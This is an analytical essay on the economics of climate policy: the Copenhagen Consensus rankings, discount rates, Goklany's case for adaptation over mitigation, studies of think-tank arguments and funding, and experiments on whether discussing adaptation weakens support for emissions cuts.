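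Yohe and his co-authors blamed the failure of mitigation alone on "faulty design". In that scenario only industrial countries cut emissions, and they had to spend about the same share of income every year. When the model let all countries take part and choose the cheapest time to act, the benefit-cost ratio rose from 0.9 to 3.3 for the same $800 billion. The cheapest schedule delayed the deep cuts. Annual emissions were 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, against 44 billion with no policy, and 20 billion tonnes in 2100, against 67 billion. So the result supports a long-term commitment to mitigation, but not steep early cuts. It also relies on governments in the 2060s and 2070s to make the deep cuts, and Yohe and his co-authors called such a schedule possibly unrealistic.

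Research without mitigation, which ranked fourteenth, was not among the three options that Yohe and his co-authors had recommended for comparison. It drew on work by Chris Green, an economist at McGill University, who thought energy research might return eleven times its cost. Lomborg argues that if clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuels, everyone will switch, including people in China and India. Yohe replied that research is worth less when nobody has a reason to adopt its results. Equipment that captures carbon from a power station, for example, always adds to the cost of electricity, so no company will buy it while emitting carbon is free. Lomborg's argument works better for solar panels, but they became cheap partly because governments subsidised people to install them, which goes beyond funding research.

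### Why the discount rate matters so much

Most of the benefits of mitigation arrive many decades after the costs, so the ratios depend heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. To find the present value, they divide the future benefit by (1 + rate) once for each year until it arrives.

Suppose a policy costs 10 today and prevents damage of 100 a century from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the benefit is worth 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰⁰ today, or about 0.8, far less than the policy costs. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, is usually associated with a rate of 1.4%. Changing only the rate to 1.4% makes the benefit worth 100 ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about 25, which is two and a half times the cost. The policy breaks even at a rate of about 2.3%.

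This explains much of the 2004 result. William Cline, who wrote that round's climate paper, gave his "optimal" carbon tax a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1 and the Kyoto Protocol 1.77, according to the excerpt in Grist's *Bjorn Lomborg and climate change mitigation*. People usually discount the future because they care less about benefits that come later and because they expect later generations to be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less. Cline rejected the first reason but accepted the second, which gave him a discount rate of about 1.5%. By his own account, the costs of his optimal tax would exceed its benefits at any rate above roughly 2.5%. Thomas Schelling, a panel member, and Robert Mendelsohn, one of the paper's two official critics, both thought Cline's rate was too low.

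Yohe and his co-authors used a discount rate that started at 5% and fell to 4% by the end of the century, to match what investors can earn. By this reasoning, a society should pay no more today to prevent $1 million of damage in 2100 than it would have to invest now to have $1 million by then. This is sound if someone actually makes the investment and leaves it to the people who suffer the damage. If the money is spent on current consumption instead, those people are not compensated. Still, the choice of discount rate does not settle the whole dispute, because well-timed mitigation reached its benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 at the high rate.

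### The case for Lomborg's priorities

Lomborg's argument is most persuasive for a donor who has a fixed sum to give away. The 2004 panel estimated that spending $27 billion on controlling HIV/AIDS would prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010. The vitamin A and zinc programme ranked first in 2008 would have cost $60 million a year. A child who dies of malaria this year gains nothing from a cooler climate in 2100. Spending the money on emissions cuts instead would delay help for today's poorest families in order to benefit people in 2100, who will probably be much richer.

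Economic growth is also a kind of adaptation. Scoop's *The Copenhagen Consensus and Global Warming*, which is mostly a defence of the palm oil industry, quotes Schelling's view that "the best defense against climate change in the developing countries" is their own development. Better schools make workers more productive, and richer countries can afford to protect themselves. Modelling by Yohe and his co-authors partly supports him. In the poorest countries they modelled, harm to health from warming shrank as incomes rose.

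But they also mapped what would happen if, by 2100, developing countries could cope with climate change as well as rich countries did around 2000. With high emissions and a climate that responds strongly to them, vulnerability fell almost everywhere by 2050, but by 2100 warming had overwhelmed the improvement. Schelling's advice therefore looks better for the next few decades than for the end of the century.

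Lomborg accepts that climate change is real. Lomborg (2013) told the US Congress that it "needs to be solved", and he and Yohe agreed in their joint article that a combination of adaptation, emissions cuts and research was necessary. Lomborg objects to large cuts with existing technology. In *Technology, not talks will save the planet* (2009), an opinion piece for an International Monetary Fund magazine, he argued that energy demand would double by 2050 and that alternatives to fossil fuels were much less ready than their promoters claimed. In Project Syndicate's *Smarter Thinking on Climate Change* (2010), he wrote that "drastic carbon cuts make no sense".

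Lomborg has sounded much like Tillerson on sea-level rise. In 2006 he told the Wall Street Journal that the sea had risen by up to a foot in the 20th century, that old people would not list this among the century's important events, and that "we fix these problems". A climate scientist who blogs as rasmus replied in *The Copenhagen Consensus* (2006) that a problem can be smaller than two world wars and still be important. Lomborg was discussing a further rise of one or two feet, and his comparison with the 20th century also holds only if that would be about as easy to fix as the smaller rise before it.

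### The choice of panel

In *Copenhagen review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) called the project "a political stunt" with a predetermined outcome. He argued that the 2004 panel leaned to the right and that the members with known views on the Kyoto Protocol opposed it. Schelling had been the first to suggest that money for climate policy would do more good as aid. Quiggin named four other Nobel laureates, including Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, whom he considered more obvious choices because of their work on growth and development. One of his readers pointed out that Lomborg had invited Arrow. According to Lomborg, Arrow thought the panel would focus too much on current problems and "miss the real issues".

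Jeffrey Sachs, in *Seeking a global solution*, was more concerned about expertise. The panel had no natural scientists or public-health specialists, and it had five days to review 32 proposals. Lomborg answered, in his introduction to the Grist excerpt, that a malaria expert would probably put malaria first and a climate expert would put climate first, so economists should set the priorities. That is a good reason to let economists do the final ranking, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the people who wrote and criticised the papers were economists too, or why the panel had so little time.

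Other panels have reached different results, though not in the way Quiggin's criticism would suggest. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Results of Copenhagen Consensus 2008 Youth Forum* (2008) reports that a youth panel ranked the package of adaptation, research and mitigation about twentieth and energy research alone 33rd. The young panellists preferred the option that the economists had discarded, but they didn't rank climate near the top either. When Lomborg gave a similar exercise to a group that included United Nations ambassadors in 2006, communicable diseases again ranked first. Health probably came first more because of the wording of the question than because of the panellists' politics.

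### Were the climate options set up to fail?

Mendelsohn later worried that climate change had been "set up to fail" in 2004. He considered Cline's proposals too far from the mainstream for the panel to accept, and Schelling said he would have ranked a more modest proposal higher. The economics blog post *Schelling is owed an apology (Lomborg too)* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) ridiculed the idea that Lomborg had rigged the exercise by hiring too strong an advocate of climate policy. It also noted that Mendelsohn wanted a carbon tax starting at only $2, compared with Cline's $150.

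Even a sponsor acting in good faith can leave the panel with only expensive options by choosing a passionate advocate. Sachs pointed out that both critics of Cline's paper supported early action with limits that would tighten over time. The panel expressed interest in a carbon tax that would start low and rise gradually, but did not rank it because nobody had presented it in detail. Sachs suggested that with more time, the headline might have been that the panel supported a carbon tax.

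The 2009 round partly tests that suggestion, because its options included a very low tax. Richard Tol, who had also worked on the 2008 paper, estimated the effects of global taxes starting at about $0.50, $3 and $68 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The lowest is close to Mendelsohn's $2, if he meant $2 per tonne of carbon, as economists often did at the time. Tol gave the $0.50 tax a ratio of 1.51. The panel, which again included Schelling, ranked it thirteenth out of fifteen and called it "very poor".

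So the lack of a modest option cannot fully explain the low ranks. The panel's order is also hard to derive from the ratios. The panel took a $20 carbon tax on rich countries alone from the 2008 paper and ranked it one place above the $0.50 tax. In that paper, the $20 tax had a ratio of 0.9 by itself and 2.1 with extra research.

Claudia Kemfert, who co-wrote the 2009 round's paper on methane, and Roger Pielke Jr., who criticised its paper on geoengineering, made a more specific complaint. They said that the second-ranked option, energy research, had reached the panel as a package with a low but growing carbon tax, and that the panel endorsed the research and ignored the tax. If they are right, the panel had seen a favourable case for a carbon tax, but the published list doesn't show this.

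Kemfert and Pielke also thought the panel had greatly overstated the prospects of geoengineering, which they compared to fusion energy. Research has an advantage in this kind of ranking because only a modest grant is counted as its cost, while its benefit is the value of a technology that may never work. If a $1 billion programme could produce a technology worth $500 billion, its benefit-cost ratio would be 50 at a 10% chance of success and 0.5 at a 0.1% chance, and nobody has good data for choosing between those probabilities. The panel argued that early research would reveal the limits and risks of geoengineering sooner. That justifies paying for the research, but it hardly shows that the research should rank above everything else.

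### The fixed-budget objection

Sachs traced many of the project's faults to the size of its $50 billion budget. He took this to cover five years, which made it about 0.03% of rich countries' annual income. He argued that such a small budget favours cheap, self-contained schemes over anything on the scale of an energy system or a health service. Governments had already promised to meet an aid target that would have raised about an extra $140 billion every year. Lomborg answered that pledges are not the same as spending. Mainelli (2006), in *The Copenhagen conundrum*, reports that Lomborg also thought the amount made little difference, because a larger budget would just pay for more of the list.

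Lomborg is right about projects that stand alone. If donors have money left after paying for the vitamins, they can buy bed nets without changing the order of the list. But the benefits of climate policy depend on keeping it in place for decades. When Tol modelled a carbon tax that lasted only ten years, its benefits were less than 1% of its costs.

Tol himself developed the objection furthest in *An Updated Analysis of Carbon Dioxide Emission Abatement*, his paper for the 2012 round. He wrote that emissions cuts ranked low because of the rules of the exercise and that the 2009 conclusions were "unsupported". With a fixed budget, the best strategy is to fund the policies with the highest benefit-cost ratios until the money runs out. A policy with a ratio of 2 is then passed over for one with a ratio of 10, even though it too would leave the world better off. Without a fixed budget, governments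 should adopt every policy with a ratio above 1, borrowing if necessary. A carbon tax also raises money, so a government doesn't have to fund it from any budget.

In 2004 some panel members made a similar point about trade, arguing that governments should liberalise it whatever the budget, since doing so need not involve any spending. In 2008 the panel ranked a world trade agreement second and charged it $0 of the $75 billion budget, although the panel expected modest adjustment costs. A carbon tax also imposes costs on the economy rather than on the treasury, but the climate paper charged those costs against the budget in full. The Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively*, which defends the project, acknowledges that a fixed budget excludes some proposals whose benefits exceed their costs, but a reader who sees "mitigation only" in thirtieth place could easily miss that.

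Tol's objection does not justify drastic cuts. The $68 tax, which he thought roughly matched the European Union's long-term target, had a ratio of 0.02. He then adjusted the ratios to give more weight to losses among the poor, allow for uncertainty, and raise his model's low damage estimates to the average in the literature. The ratio rose to almost 9 for the $0.50 tax and from 0.26 to about 1.5 for the $3 tax, but only to 0.12 for the $68 tax. All of these figures use a discount rate of about 5%, so someone who accepts Cline's reasons for a low rate would not accept them. For anyone else, they support Lomborg's opposition to very steep cuts but contradict the low ranking of modest ones.

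### Catastrophic risk

A single best estimate of warming leaves out the possibility that the climate is much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected. When Yohe and his co-authors included a range of possible sensitivities, the ratio for well-timed mitigation rose from 3.3 to 6.9, because the worst cases contribute most to the average, as they do with sea-level rise.

Cline's "value-at-risk" tax, which came last in 2004, was meant to insure against the worst cases. He assumed that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 9.3°C, the top of the range he considered plausible, and that unchecked emissions would then destroy 68% of world output by 2300. The tax would start at $450 a tonne, and he calculated that its benefits would be 3.8 times its costs. That ratio holds only if warming is that extreme, so it overstates what the tax would be worth on average. The IPCC's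 2021 assessment put the very likely range for the same warming at 2 to 5°C, which suggests that the panel was right to treat Cline's case as unlikely.

The 2009 panel noted that anyone evaluating emissions cuts should take unlikely but severe outcomes into account, and it valued geoengineering partly because it could work quickly in an emergency. Tol accepted that geoengineering might have a place, but called it a temporary fix that does nothing about ocean acidification. He also found that uncertainty does not always strengthen the case for action. Published studies that allowed for uncertainty tended to estimate less damage, probably because they were more sophisticated in other ways, although disagreement between studies pushed the estimated damage back up.

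### Climate policy as a rival to foreign aid

Michael Grubb, an economist and a lead author of several IPCC reports, objected that no government plans to deduct the cost of an emissions trading system from its foreign aid. Electricity customers and motorists would pay most of it, and they would keep the money if the policy were not adopted. Quiggin asked why Lomborg compared health care in poor countries with climate policy rather than with military spending, advertising or cosmetic surgery. Lomborg answered that people do not buy those things to do good abroad. But as Quiggin replied, that is largely true of climate policy as well, since rich countries also cut emissions to protect their own coasts.

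Quiggin added that global emissions trading could help poor countries directly, because rich countries would buy permits from them. Lomborg thought voters would never accept such large transfers. He may have been right, but the argument is awkward for him because he wants rich countries to send more money to poor ones.

The best defence of the comparison is that politicians have limited attention as well as limited money. Some budgets do contain both items, such as the aid budget of a government that pays for clean energy abroad. By Lomborg's account, Denmark spent millions more on HIV/AIDS after the disease topped the 2004 list, so the rankings may have helped some of the people they were about. That doesn't show cutting climate spending would have the same effect. Kemfert and Pielke thought the comparison was mistaken even within climate policy, because clean energy, research and reducing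 vulnerability support one another and "must all go forward at once".

### What a ranking can show about its sponsor

None of these faults proves that Lomborg was insincere. The panel's ranking is evidence of what its members thought of the options they were given, and Quiggin himself found that they had approached the task in "a serious and fairminded way". The sponsor's influence came from choosing the question, the budget and whom to invite, and a sincere believer in aid might have made the same choices as someone who wanted to block the Kyoto Protocol.

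Lomborg's use of the results is better evidence. Quiggin complained that Lomborg said very little about the proposals at the top of the list and a lot about those at the bottom. More than half of one newspaper article was about not spending much on climate change. A reader objected that the same article had four paragraphs on HIV/AIDS, hunger, trade and malaria, and that someone who thinks politicians overrate climate change will naturally say so. Quiggin suggested the useful test of looking for occasions when Lomborg had asked for more money for his top priorities without mentioning cuts to environmental spending. *Best Things First* partly passes this test, since it is mainly a case for spending more on the poor, but it came out almost twenty years later.

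Quiggin got some of his own evidence wrong. He criticised Lomborg for keeping quiet when the Bush administration failed to spend the money it had promised for AIDS, then added a correction saying that the unspent money belonged to a different aid programme and that some of the AIDS money had been paid out.

Lomborg also published his critics. The Center put Tol's paper, which refers to the exercise's "silly rules", on its own website. *Climate Change* (Tol, Galiana and colleagues, 2014), a chapter in the book of the 2012 round, repeats the objection to fixed budgets. Lomborg would have had little reason to print such criticism if he only wanted a convenient headline. But publishing the chapter did him little harm, because far more people read the headline.

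The project's funding is weaker evidence. Its early money came from the Danish government and foundations, including the charitable arm of the brewer Carlsberg, according to strategy+business. *Copenhagen Consensus Center*, a profile on DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, lists a $200,000 gift in 2013 from the foundation of hedge fund manager Paul Singer. That gift came after all the rankings described here, so it cannot have influenced them. Donors also often support people who already agree with them.

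## What free-market think tanks argued

In February 2008, a few months before the second Copenhagen panel met, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published Indur Goklany's *What to Do about Climate Change*. It made a more direct case for adaptation than any of the panel's rankings. Goklany argued that bed nets, better crops and coastal defences would save far more lives than emissions cuts and cost much less. He also thought governments should aim to maximise wealth rather than minimise carbon dioxide, because richer societies cope better with almost any threat. He left some room for mitigation, since he objected to "overly aggressive" cuts and limited his main claim to the short and medium term.

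### Lives saved per dollar

Goklany took most of his figures from sources that supporters of emissions cuts trusted. The most important was a set of studies sponsored by the British government, many of whose authors also wrote IPCC reports. The studies estimated how many people would be at risk from hunger, coastal flooding and other threats in 2085 under four IPCC scenarios, which assume no new climate policy but differ in population, growth and energy use. Goklany adapted malaria figures from an earlier version of the studies. He assumed that deaths would rise or fall in proportion to the number of people at risk.

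In the warmest scenario, hunger, malaria and coastal flooding together kill about 2.3 million people in 2085. Warming accounts for 237,000 of those deaths, or 10%. In the other scenarios, its share is around 4%. So even if governments could keep the climate as it was in 1990, at least 90% of the deaths would still occur. The Kyoto Protocol, which he expected to cost industrial countries at least $165 billion a year, would prevent at most about 1% of the deaths.

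Goklany compared this with what he called focused adaptation. According to a United Nations estimate, $3 billion a year would cut malaria deaths by 75%, and he tripled the cost to allow for a larger population at risk in 2085. He added $15 billion a year to halve hunger and $10 billion to protect coasts. The total of $34 billion was about a fifth of his figure for Kyoto, and he calculated that it would prevent 50–75% of the deaths.

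This is a strong argument for buying bed nets. They protect a child whether or not the climate changes, and identifying where malaria is doesn't require a local climate forecast. The benefits also arrive soon after the spending, so the choice of discount rate, which strongly affected the Copenhagen rankings, hardly matters.

It is a weaker argument against cutting emissions. Most of the deaths in Goklany's total have nothing to do with warming, so no climate policy could prevent them. As with the Copenhagen rankings, a government without a fixed budget can buy the bed nets either way, and still needs to know whether emissions cuts are worth their cost. Marginal Revolution's *What to do about climate change?* (2008) called Goklany's paper intelligent throughout, but asked whether the choice was really either/or and saw no argument in it against a carbon tax that paid for cuts in other taxes.

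Goklany also tested only two climate policies, which he described as the two ends of the spectrum. One was Kyoto, a modest first step, and the other was stopping warming at its 1990 level, which nobody could have done. The policies governments were debating for the rest of the century fell between these two, and his results do not include them.

### Richer and warmer, or poorer and cooler

Goklany's second argument was about income. He took the Stern Review's near-worst-case estimate of climate damage for 2200, a loss equivalent to 35.2% of income, and applied it to the warmest scenario a century earlier, in 2100. For the cooler scenarios he reduced the loss in proportion to the square of the warming. The table shows the results for three of his four scenarios, with incomes in 1990 dollars.

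| | Richest and warmest | Coolest | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2085 | 4.0°C | 2.1°C | 3.3°C |
| Income per person in developing countries in 2100, before climate damage | $66,500 | $40,200 | $11,000 |
| The same, after climate damage | $43,092 | $36,300 | $8,365 |
| Deaths from hunger, malaria and flooding in 2085 | 2.30 million | 2.10 million | 6.30 million |

Even with this damage, people in developing countries end up best off in the warmest world. The Cato Institute's press release summed up the finding as a choice between a richer, warmer world and a poorer, cooler one. The poorest world is cooler than the richest but has almost three times as many deaths, which supports Goklany's view that poverty can matter more than temperature. The coolest world, however, has slightly fewer deaths than the richest. Goklany attributed results like this to impact studies that underestimate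 how well rich societies adapt.

But the scenarios differ in much more than their emissions. The IPCC assumed rapid technological change and low population growth in the richest one, so its people are not rich simply because they burn more coal. The IPCC had also published another scenario with the same rapid growth but a shift away from fossil fuels. In that scenario, the world economy is slightly larger in 2100, and the IPCC's 2007 assessment projected about 2.4°C of warming by the 2090s instead of 4°C. Goklany left it out because the British studies had not estimated its effects. The two scenarios don't prove that such growth is possible, but they show that the IPCC did not assume a richer world had to be a hotter one.

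A fairer test would keep the economy the same and change only the warming. Under Goklany's formula, holding warming to 2.1°C in the richest scenario would cut climate damage from 35.2% of income to 9.7%, a gain of about $17,000 a year for each person in a developing country. That figure relies on his deliberately extreme damage estimate, but if damage at 4°C were only 5% of income, the same reduction in warming would still be worth about $2,400. Goklany's table does not include the cost of reducing emissions within a scenario, so it can't show whether the cuts would cost more or less than these gains.

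His table does strengthen one argument for Lomborg's priorities, that today's poor should not go without help for the sake of richer people in 2100. In the table, people in 2100 are still richer than today's poor even after severe climate damage. The argument is weaker if rich countries pay for the emissions cuts.

*Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, by Flack, Cook and colleagues, found a different gap in shorter versions of the argument. The paper examined paragraphs from mostly American think tanks and blogs and reconstructed the typical reasoning: climate action reduces wealth, and wealth makes people more resilient, so it is better to adapt. This reasoning works only if failing to cut emissions would not also reduce people's wealth or their ability to adapt. Many short articles probably rely on that unstated premise, but Goklany does not, because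 he subtracts climate damage from income.

Flack and her co-authors found fallacies in all 46 claims they analysed, but their method made this likely. When an argument was probabilistic, they replaced it with an example that claimed certainty. They would have excluded a careful writer's argument that adaptation will probably be the better investment.

### Growth, gradual damage and the poorest

The case for getting rich first depends on sustained economic growth. Average income in developing countries was $875 in 1990, and it would have to grow about 4% a year for 110 years to reach $66,500 by 2100. South Korea and a few other countries have grown faster than that for decades, but no country has done so for a century. Even the poorest scenario assumes growth of about 2.3% a year.

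Goklany doubted long-range climate forecasts. In *Reducing Vulnerability to Climate-Sensitive Risks is the Best Insurance Policy* (2008), his contribution to a Cato Unbound online debate, he called projections beyond a few decades "inherently suspect". His Cato paper quotes a warning that nobody can project social and economic systems even semi-realistically for more than 5 to 10 years. He used such projections anyway, partly because the impact studies he was answering were based on them. But the doubt applies at least as much to incomes in 2100 as to temperatures.

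If economies grow more slowly than expected, people may face a lot of warming with little money to adapt to it. In Goklany's figures, warming causes more deaths in the poorest scenario (282,000 in 2085) than in the warmest. Emissions cuts would therefore act as insurance, because they would be most useful in the future where adaptation fails. A defender of Goklany could reply that expensive cuts would slow growth and make that future more likely. This reply is stronger against cuts that raise energy prices in India than against cuts in the United States.

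Goklany also assumed in his calculations that damage rises smoothly. He left out severe events such as the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets because scientists thought they were unlikely to occur this century, and the British studies had left them out too. But deaths in 2085 are a poor measure of the harm from emissions that will keep the sea rising for centuries afterwards, and it can be worth paying to reduce a risk even if it is small in each decade.

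Goklany's estimates for hunger depend on extra carbon dioxide helping crops to grow. With that effect, warming in the warmest scenario adds 28 million people to the 105 million who would be at risk of hunger anyway. Goklany acknowledged that if the effect were zero, warming would put more people at risk in that scenario than all other causes combined. He thought a zero effect very unlikely, and a smaller effect is indeed more plausible than none. He also answered pessimists about farming well by pointing out that the British studies included only existing technology, which he compared to estimating today's harvest from the farming methods of 1920.

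Whether the poorest can afford to adapt is harder to judge from averages. Goklany cited research suggesting that malaria more or less disappears once a country's annual income reaches $3,100 per person. He concluded that few if any countries would fall below that level in 2085, because developing countries average $11,000 by 2100 even in the poorest scenario. But that average includes China, so it is a poor guide to incomes in countries such as Chad. And if growth does eliminate malaria, most of the deaths his programme is supposed to prevent in 2085 would not occur even without it, because malaria accounts for about three quarters of the total in the richest scenario. Goklany admitted that he had probably overestimated deaths. His case for spending on malaria is therefore much stronger for 2008 than for 2085.

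People who earn a few dollars a day can't pay for national malaria programmes or sea walls, so others would have to provide much of the $34 billion. The same Marginal Revolution post asked who was now obliged to push for anti-malarial foreign aid, Goklany or Cato, and whether the real intention was to do little or nothing about carbon. The UN's recent estimates of what developing countries will need for adaptation run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They cover many more hazards than Goklany's three, but they suggest a full programme would cost far more than his.

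### Other positions in the free-market camp

Free-market writers disagree about how far to take this argument. The R Street Institute's *A practical approach to climate change* calls a prosperous and dynamic economy "probably more important than any other public policy", which is close to Goklany's view. But the think tank also recommends taxing carbon dioxide and cutting other taxes in exchange. It wants governments to stop subsidising activities that worsen climate change or discourage people from adapting.

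Oren Cass, who had written about the costs of climate change for the Manhattan Institute, another free-market think tank, told the House Budget Committee in *Cass Testimony* that climate change was a serious problem and required a policy response. He asked for "adaptation as well as mitigation". He pointed out that cutting American emissions would not eliminate the damage caused by global emissions, and used this to argue for preparing as well as cutting emissions, not for giving up on cuts.

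Cato's blog often took a different line from Goklany. A post in October 2016 defended "lukewarming", the view that climate change is real but not dangerous, which would leave little to adapt to. Goklany had accepted a loss of more than a third of income for the sake of argument and claimed that people would still be better off. Although the two arguments differ, both count against the same regulations.

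### How often think tanks recommend adaptation

Three researchers coded the arguments in about 2,500 climate articles that four think tanks posted on their blogs between 2008 and 2016. The American think tanks were Cato and the Heritage Foundation, and the German ones were the Liberales Institut in Berlin and EIKE, which denies human-caused warming. The researchers started with a list of arguments from earlier work. As they read, they had to add the claim that adaptation is more appropriate than mitigation, because the think tanks kept presenting emissions cuts as costly, inefficient or too late.

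The adapt-instead argument was common enough for the researchers to give it its own code, but they do not describe it among the leading arguments of any of the four think tanks. Heritage most often argued that climate policy would damage the economy, a claim that appeared in 55.7% of its articles. The same claim appeared in 26.2% of the Liberales Institut's articles, 12.8% of EIKE's and 11% of Cato's. Cato more often argued that the risks were exaggerated. In a trial on 30 articles, the coders' agreement scored 0.603 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against relying on scores below about 0.67, so small differences between the think tanks may not mean much, although the coders discussed difficult cases afterwards.

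*Dominant counter-frames in influential climate contrarian European think tanks* (Almiron, Boykoff and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,669 texts that eight organisations in six European countries published between 1994 and 2018. It did not count adaptation separately. The claim that climate change is happening but other problems are just as serious, which was the closest category to Goklany's argument, appeared in 9% of the texts. The claim that climate policy would be worse than warming appeared in 39%, and fewer than 7% presented technology as a solution.

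EIKE alone supplied 73% of these texts, so the totals mostly describe one German organisation. Denial that warming was happening appeared in 22% of all the texts, but in about 11% of those from the other seven organisations. More recently, researchers sorted 803 posts on X from twelve European organisations known for opposing climate policy. The main themes were economic costs, ideology, technological solutions and doubts about official science. Adaptation was again not a separate theme.

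The largest study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021), covers far more material but is even less informative about adaptation. Its 255,449 documents came from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs, and were published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers labelled thousands of paragraphs by hand, and the researchers used these to train a computer model that classified the rest. The model sorted claims into fairly broad groups because there were too few labelled examples for narrower ones.

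"Better to adapt" is one of those narrower claims. The taxonomy groups it with other claims that policies are ineffective or flawed, including complaints about green jobs and China's emissions. On a test set, the model found only 44% of the paragraphs in that group. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published results how often think tanks recommended adaptation.

The study also can't show how often they opposed adaptation, because its category for harmful climate policies covers both mitigation and adaptation. An attack on a carbon tax and an attack on public spending for sea walls would count as the same claim. Almiron and colleagues describe organisations of this kind as opposing substantive action of both sorts, but that is part of their definition of the movement, and they didn't measure it. It is hard to believe that a think tank sincerely recommends adaptation if it also opposes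 every proposal to pay for it.

The volunteers who labelled the paragraphs worked on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial. That gave them the necessary knowledge, but may also have made them quick to see contrarian claims. In a test, they correctly labelled more than 85% of the paragraphs in each group of claims, but only half of the paragraphs that made no contrarian claim. At least three people labelled each paragraph and the researchers used the majority label, which should have removed some of these errors. The labels show which claims appeared, not whether they were true.

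### Arguments that follow the bills

The computer model is better suited to tracking changes over time. If it misses about the same share of claims every year, the trend can be right even though the totals are too low. Coan and colleagues found that think tanks argued more often that climate policies are harmful after a bill was announced in Congress, and again before a vote. In the second quarter of 2009, this argument made up more than 40% of all their claims. That June the House of Representatives narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits.

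Until about 2008, the think tanks gave roughly equal attention to attacking climate policies and attacking climate science. From then on, they focused more on policies. The 2025 study *From climate scepticism to discourses of delay in UK editorials* describes a similar change in British newspapers, where outright denial declined but other arguments against action remained. According to *Foundations of climate change denial*, a 2025 review, the older forms of denial are still prominent but keep changing in response to new evidence and policy proposals. The review relies partly on the work of Coan and his co-authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

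This timing is only limited evidence of motive. Critics could read it as a sign that think tanks choose whichever argument will stop the next bill, but people who sincerely thought Waxman-Markey would ruin the economy would also have written about it in the weeks before the vote. The bill's supporters were presumably busy then too, so comparing both sides' output would help. Even that comparison couldn't establish sincerity, because an analyst who believes an argument and one who doesn't can publish identical papers on the same day.

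The timing doesn't show much about adaptation either. Waxman-Markey set aside some of its permits to pay for adaptation at home and abroad, so anyone who attacked the whole bill was also opposing that money, perhaps without thinking about it. The counts also don't measure what effect the papers had. The House passed the bill when the attacks were at their peak, and the bill later failed in the Senate.

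The trend in claims that clean energy won't work is harder to explain by the legislative calendar. These claims became more common over the two decades and reached their highest share in the second quarter of 2020, while the cost of renewable energy was falling fast. Think tanks that complained about cost seem not to have responded to this evidence. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because a grid that relies more on wind and solar power is harder to keep supplied on calm nights.

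### What the donors paid for

Coan and colleagues also compared the think tanks' arguments with their funding between 2003 and 2010. They looked at the ten donors with the most connections to organisations opposing climate policy, including foundations affiliated with the Koch family, the ExxonMobil Foundation and Donors Trust, which lets people give anonymously. They had usable data for only 14 think tanks.

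Think tanks that got a larger share of their money from these donors devoted a smaller share of their claims to attacking climate policy. When a think tank's share of funding from these donors was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its share of policy claims was about 6 points lower on average. Its share of attacks on climate science and scientists was about 4 points higher, and its share of claims that warming was unreal, natural or harmless was about 2 points higher. These differences are linked because the shares must add up to 100%.

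The study covered 14 organisations, so one or two unusual cases could change the result. It is also unclear whether donors paid for attacks on scientists or sought out organisations that were already making them. The researchers compared shares of each think tank's claims and funding, so a large think tank with many other donors could still have produced more attacks on policy in total. But the argument for adapting instead is one of the attacks on policy, which made up a smaller share of claims where the best-connected donors supplied a larger share of the money. The funding data therefore do not support the idea that these donors were paying think tanks to recommend adaptation.

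## Experiments on whether talk of adaptation weakens support for prevention

The adapt-instead argument can delay emissions cuts only if it changes what other people think or do. Many environmentalists once worried that talk of adaptation would make the public less concerned about climate change. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2009 that they had treated the subject as taboo because they feared it would undermine efforts to combat climate change. Psychologists and economists have since tested whether this fear is justified, mostly by giving some people information about adaptation and comparing their views on emissions cuts with those of people who did not get it.

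### Why the effect could go either way

Risk compensation means being less careful about a risk because one feels protected from its effects. A driver wearing a seat belt might go a little faster, and a homeowner who hears about a planned sea wall might care less about a carbon tax. Researchers have found this behaviour in some areas of health and safety, but it is hard to predict when it will occur.

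The rival hypothesis, risk salience, predicts that talk of adaptation strengthens support for prevention. People build sea walls where flooding is a risk, so news of one could make the danger more vivid and increase support for emissions cuts.

Both effects could occur in the same audience. If half the readers of an article relax and the other half become alarmed, average support for prevention may not change. A fall in support could be reasonable, because effective adaptation reduces the value of preventing each degree of warming.

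### Sea-level rise, irrigation and a British survey

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, compared people who answered questions about sea-level rise and ways of adapting to it locally with people who did not. Those who had considered adaptation were more willing to cut their own emissions, for example by flying less, whether or not they believed that climate change was real. There was weaker evidence that they also became more supportive of mitigation in general.

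Carbon News' *Think or swim ... that's our climate change choice* (2014), which appears to describe the same research, reports that the participants lived in Wellington and had first imagined how sea-level rise could affect the city. If so, imagining a flooded city may have influenced them more than thinking about adaptation. The effect may also have been modest. Victoria University of Wellington's *Perceptions of sea-level rise in Wellington City and Kapiti Coast districts* (2012), which probably summarises the same survey, states that giving people information affected almost all their answers but the effects were "usually small".

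In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) tested both hypotheses with a news article about an irrigation technology. Participants read one of three versions, which said the technology would improve efficiency, reduce emissions or make farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read either of the others, and supported a subsidy for the technology more strongly.

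This is weak evidence for risk salience. The researchers found the effect only among moderates, and a difference in one subgroup can easily be due to chance. They did not find it again in their second experiment, which was about reducing air conditioning in municipal buildings. The subsidy is also an odd measure of support for mitigation, because people who had just read that the technology protects farms from drought could favour paying for it purely as adaptation. Carrico and her co-authors claimed only partial support for risk salience, and found no evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

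In the summer of 2014, researchers surveyed a broadly representative sample of 800 people in the United Kingdom. All participants read that climate change would bring more extreme storms, floods and heatwaves. Each then read a text about either mitigation or adaptation, by either individuals or the government. On average, which text they read made no detectable difference to any of six measures, including support for mitigation policies and willingness to cut their own emissions.

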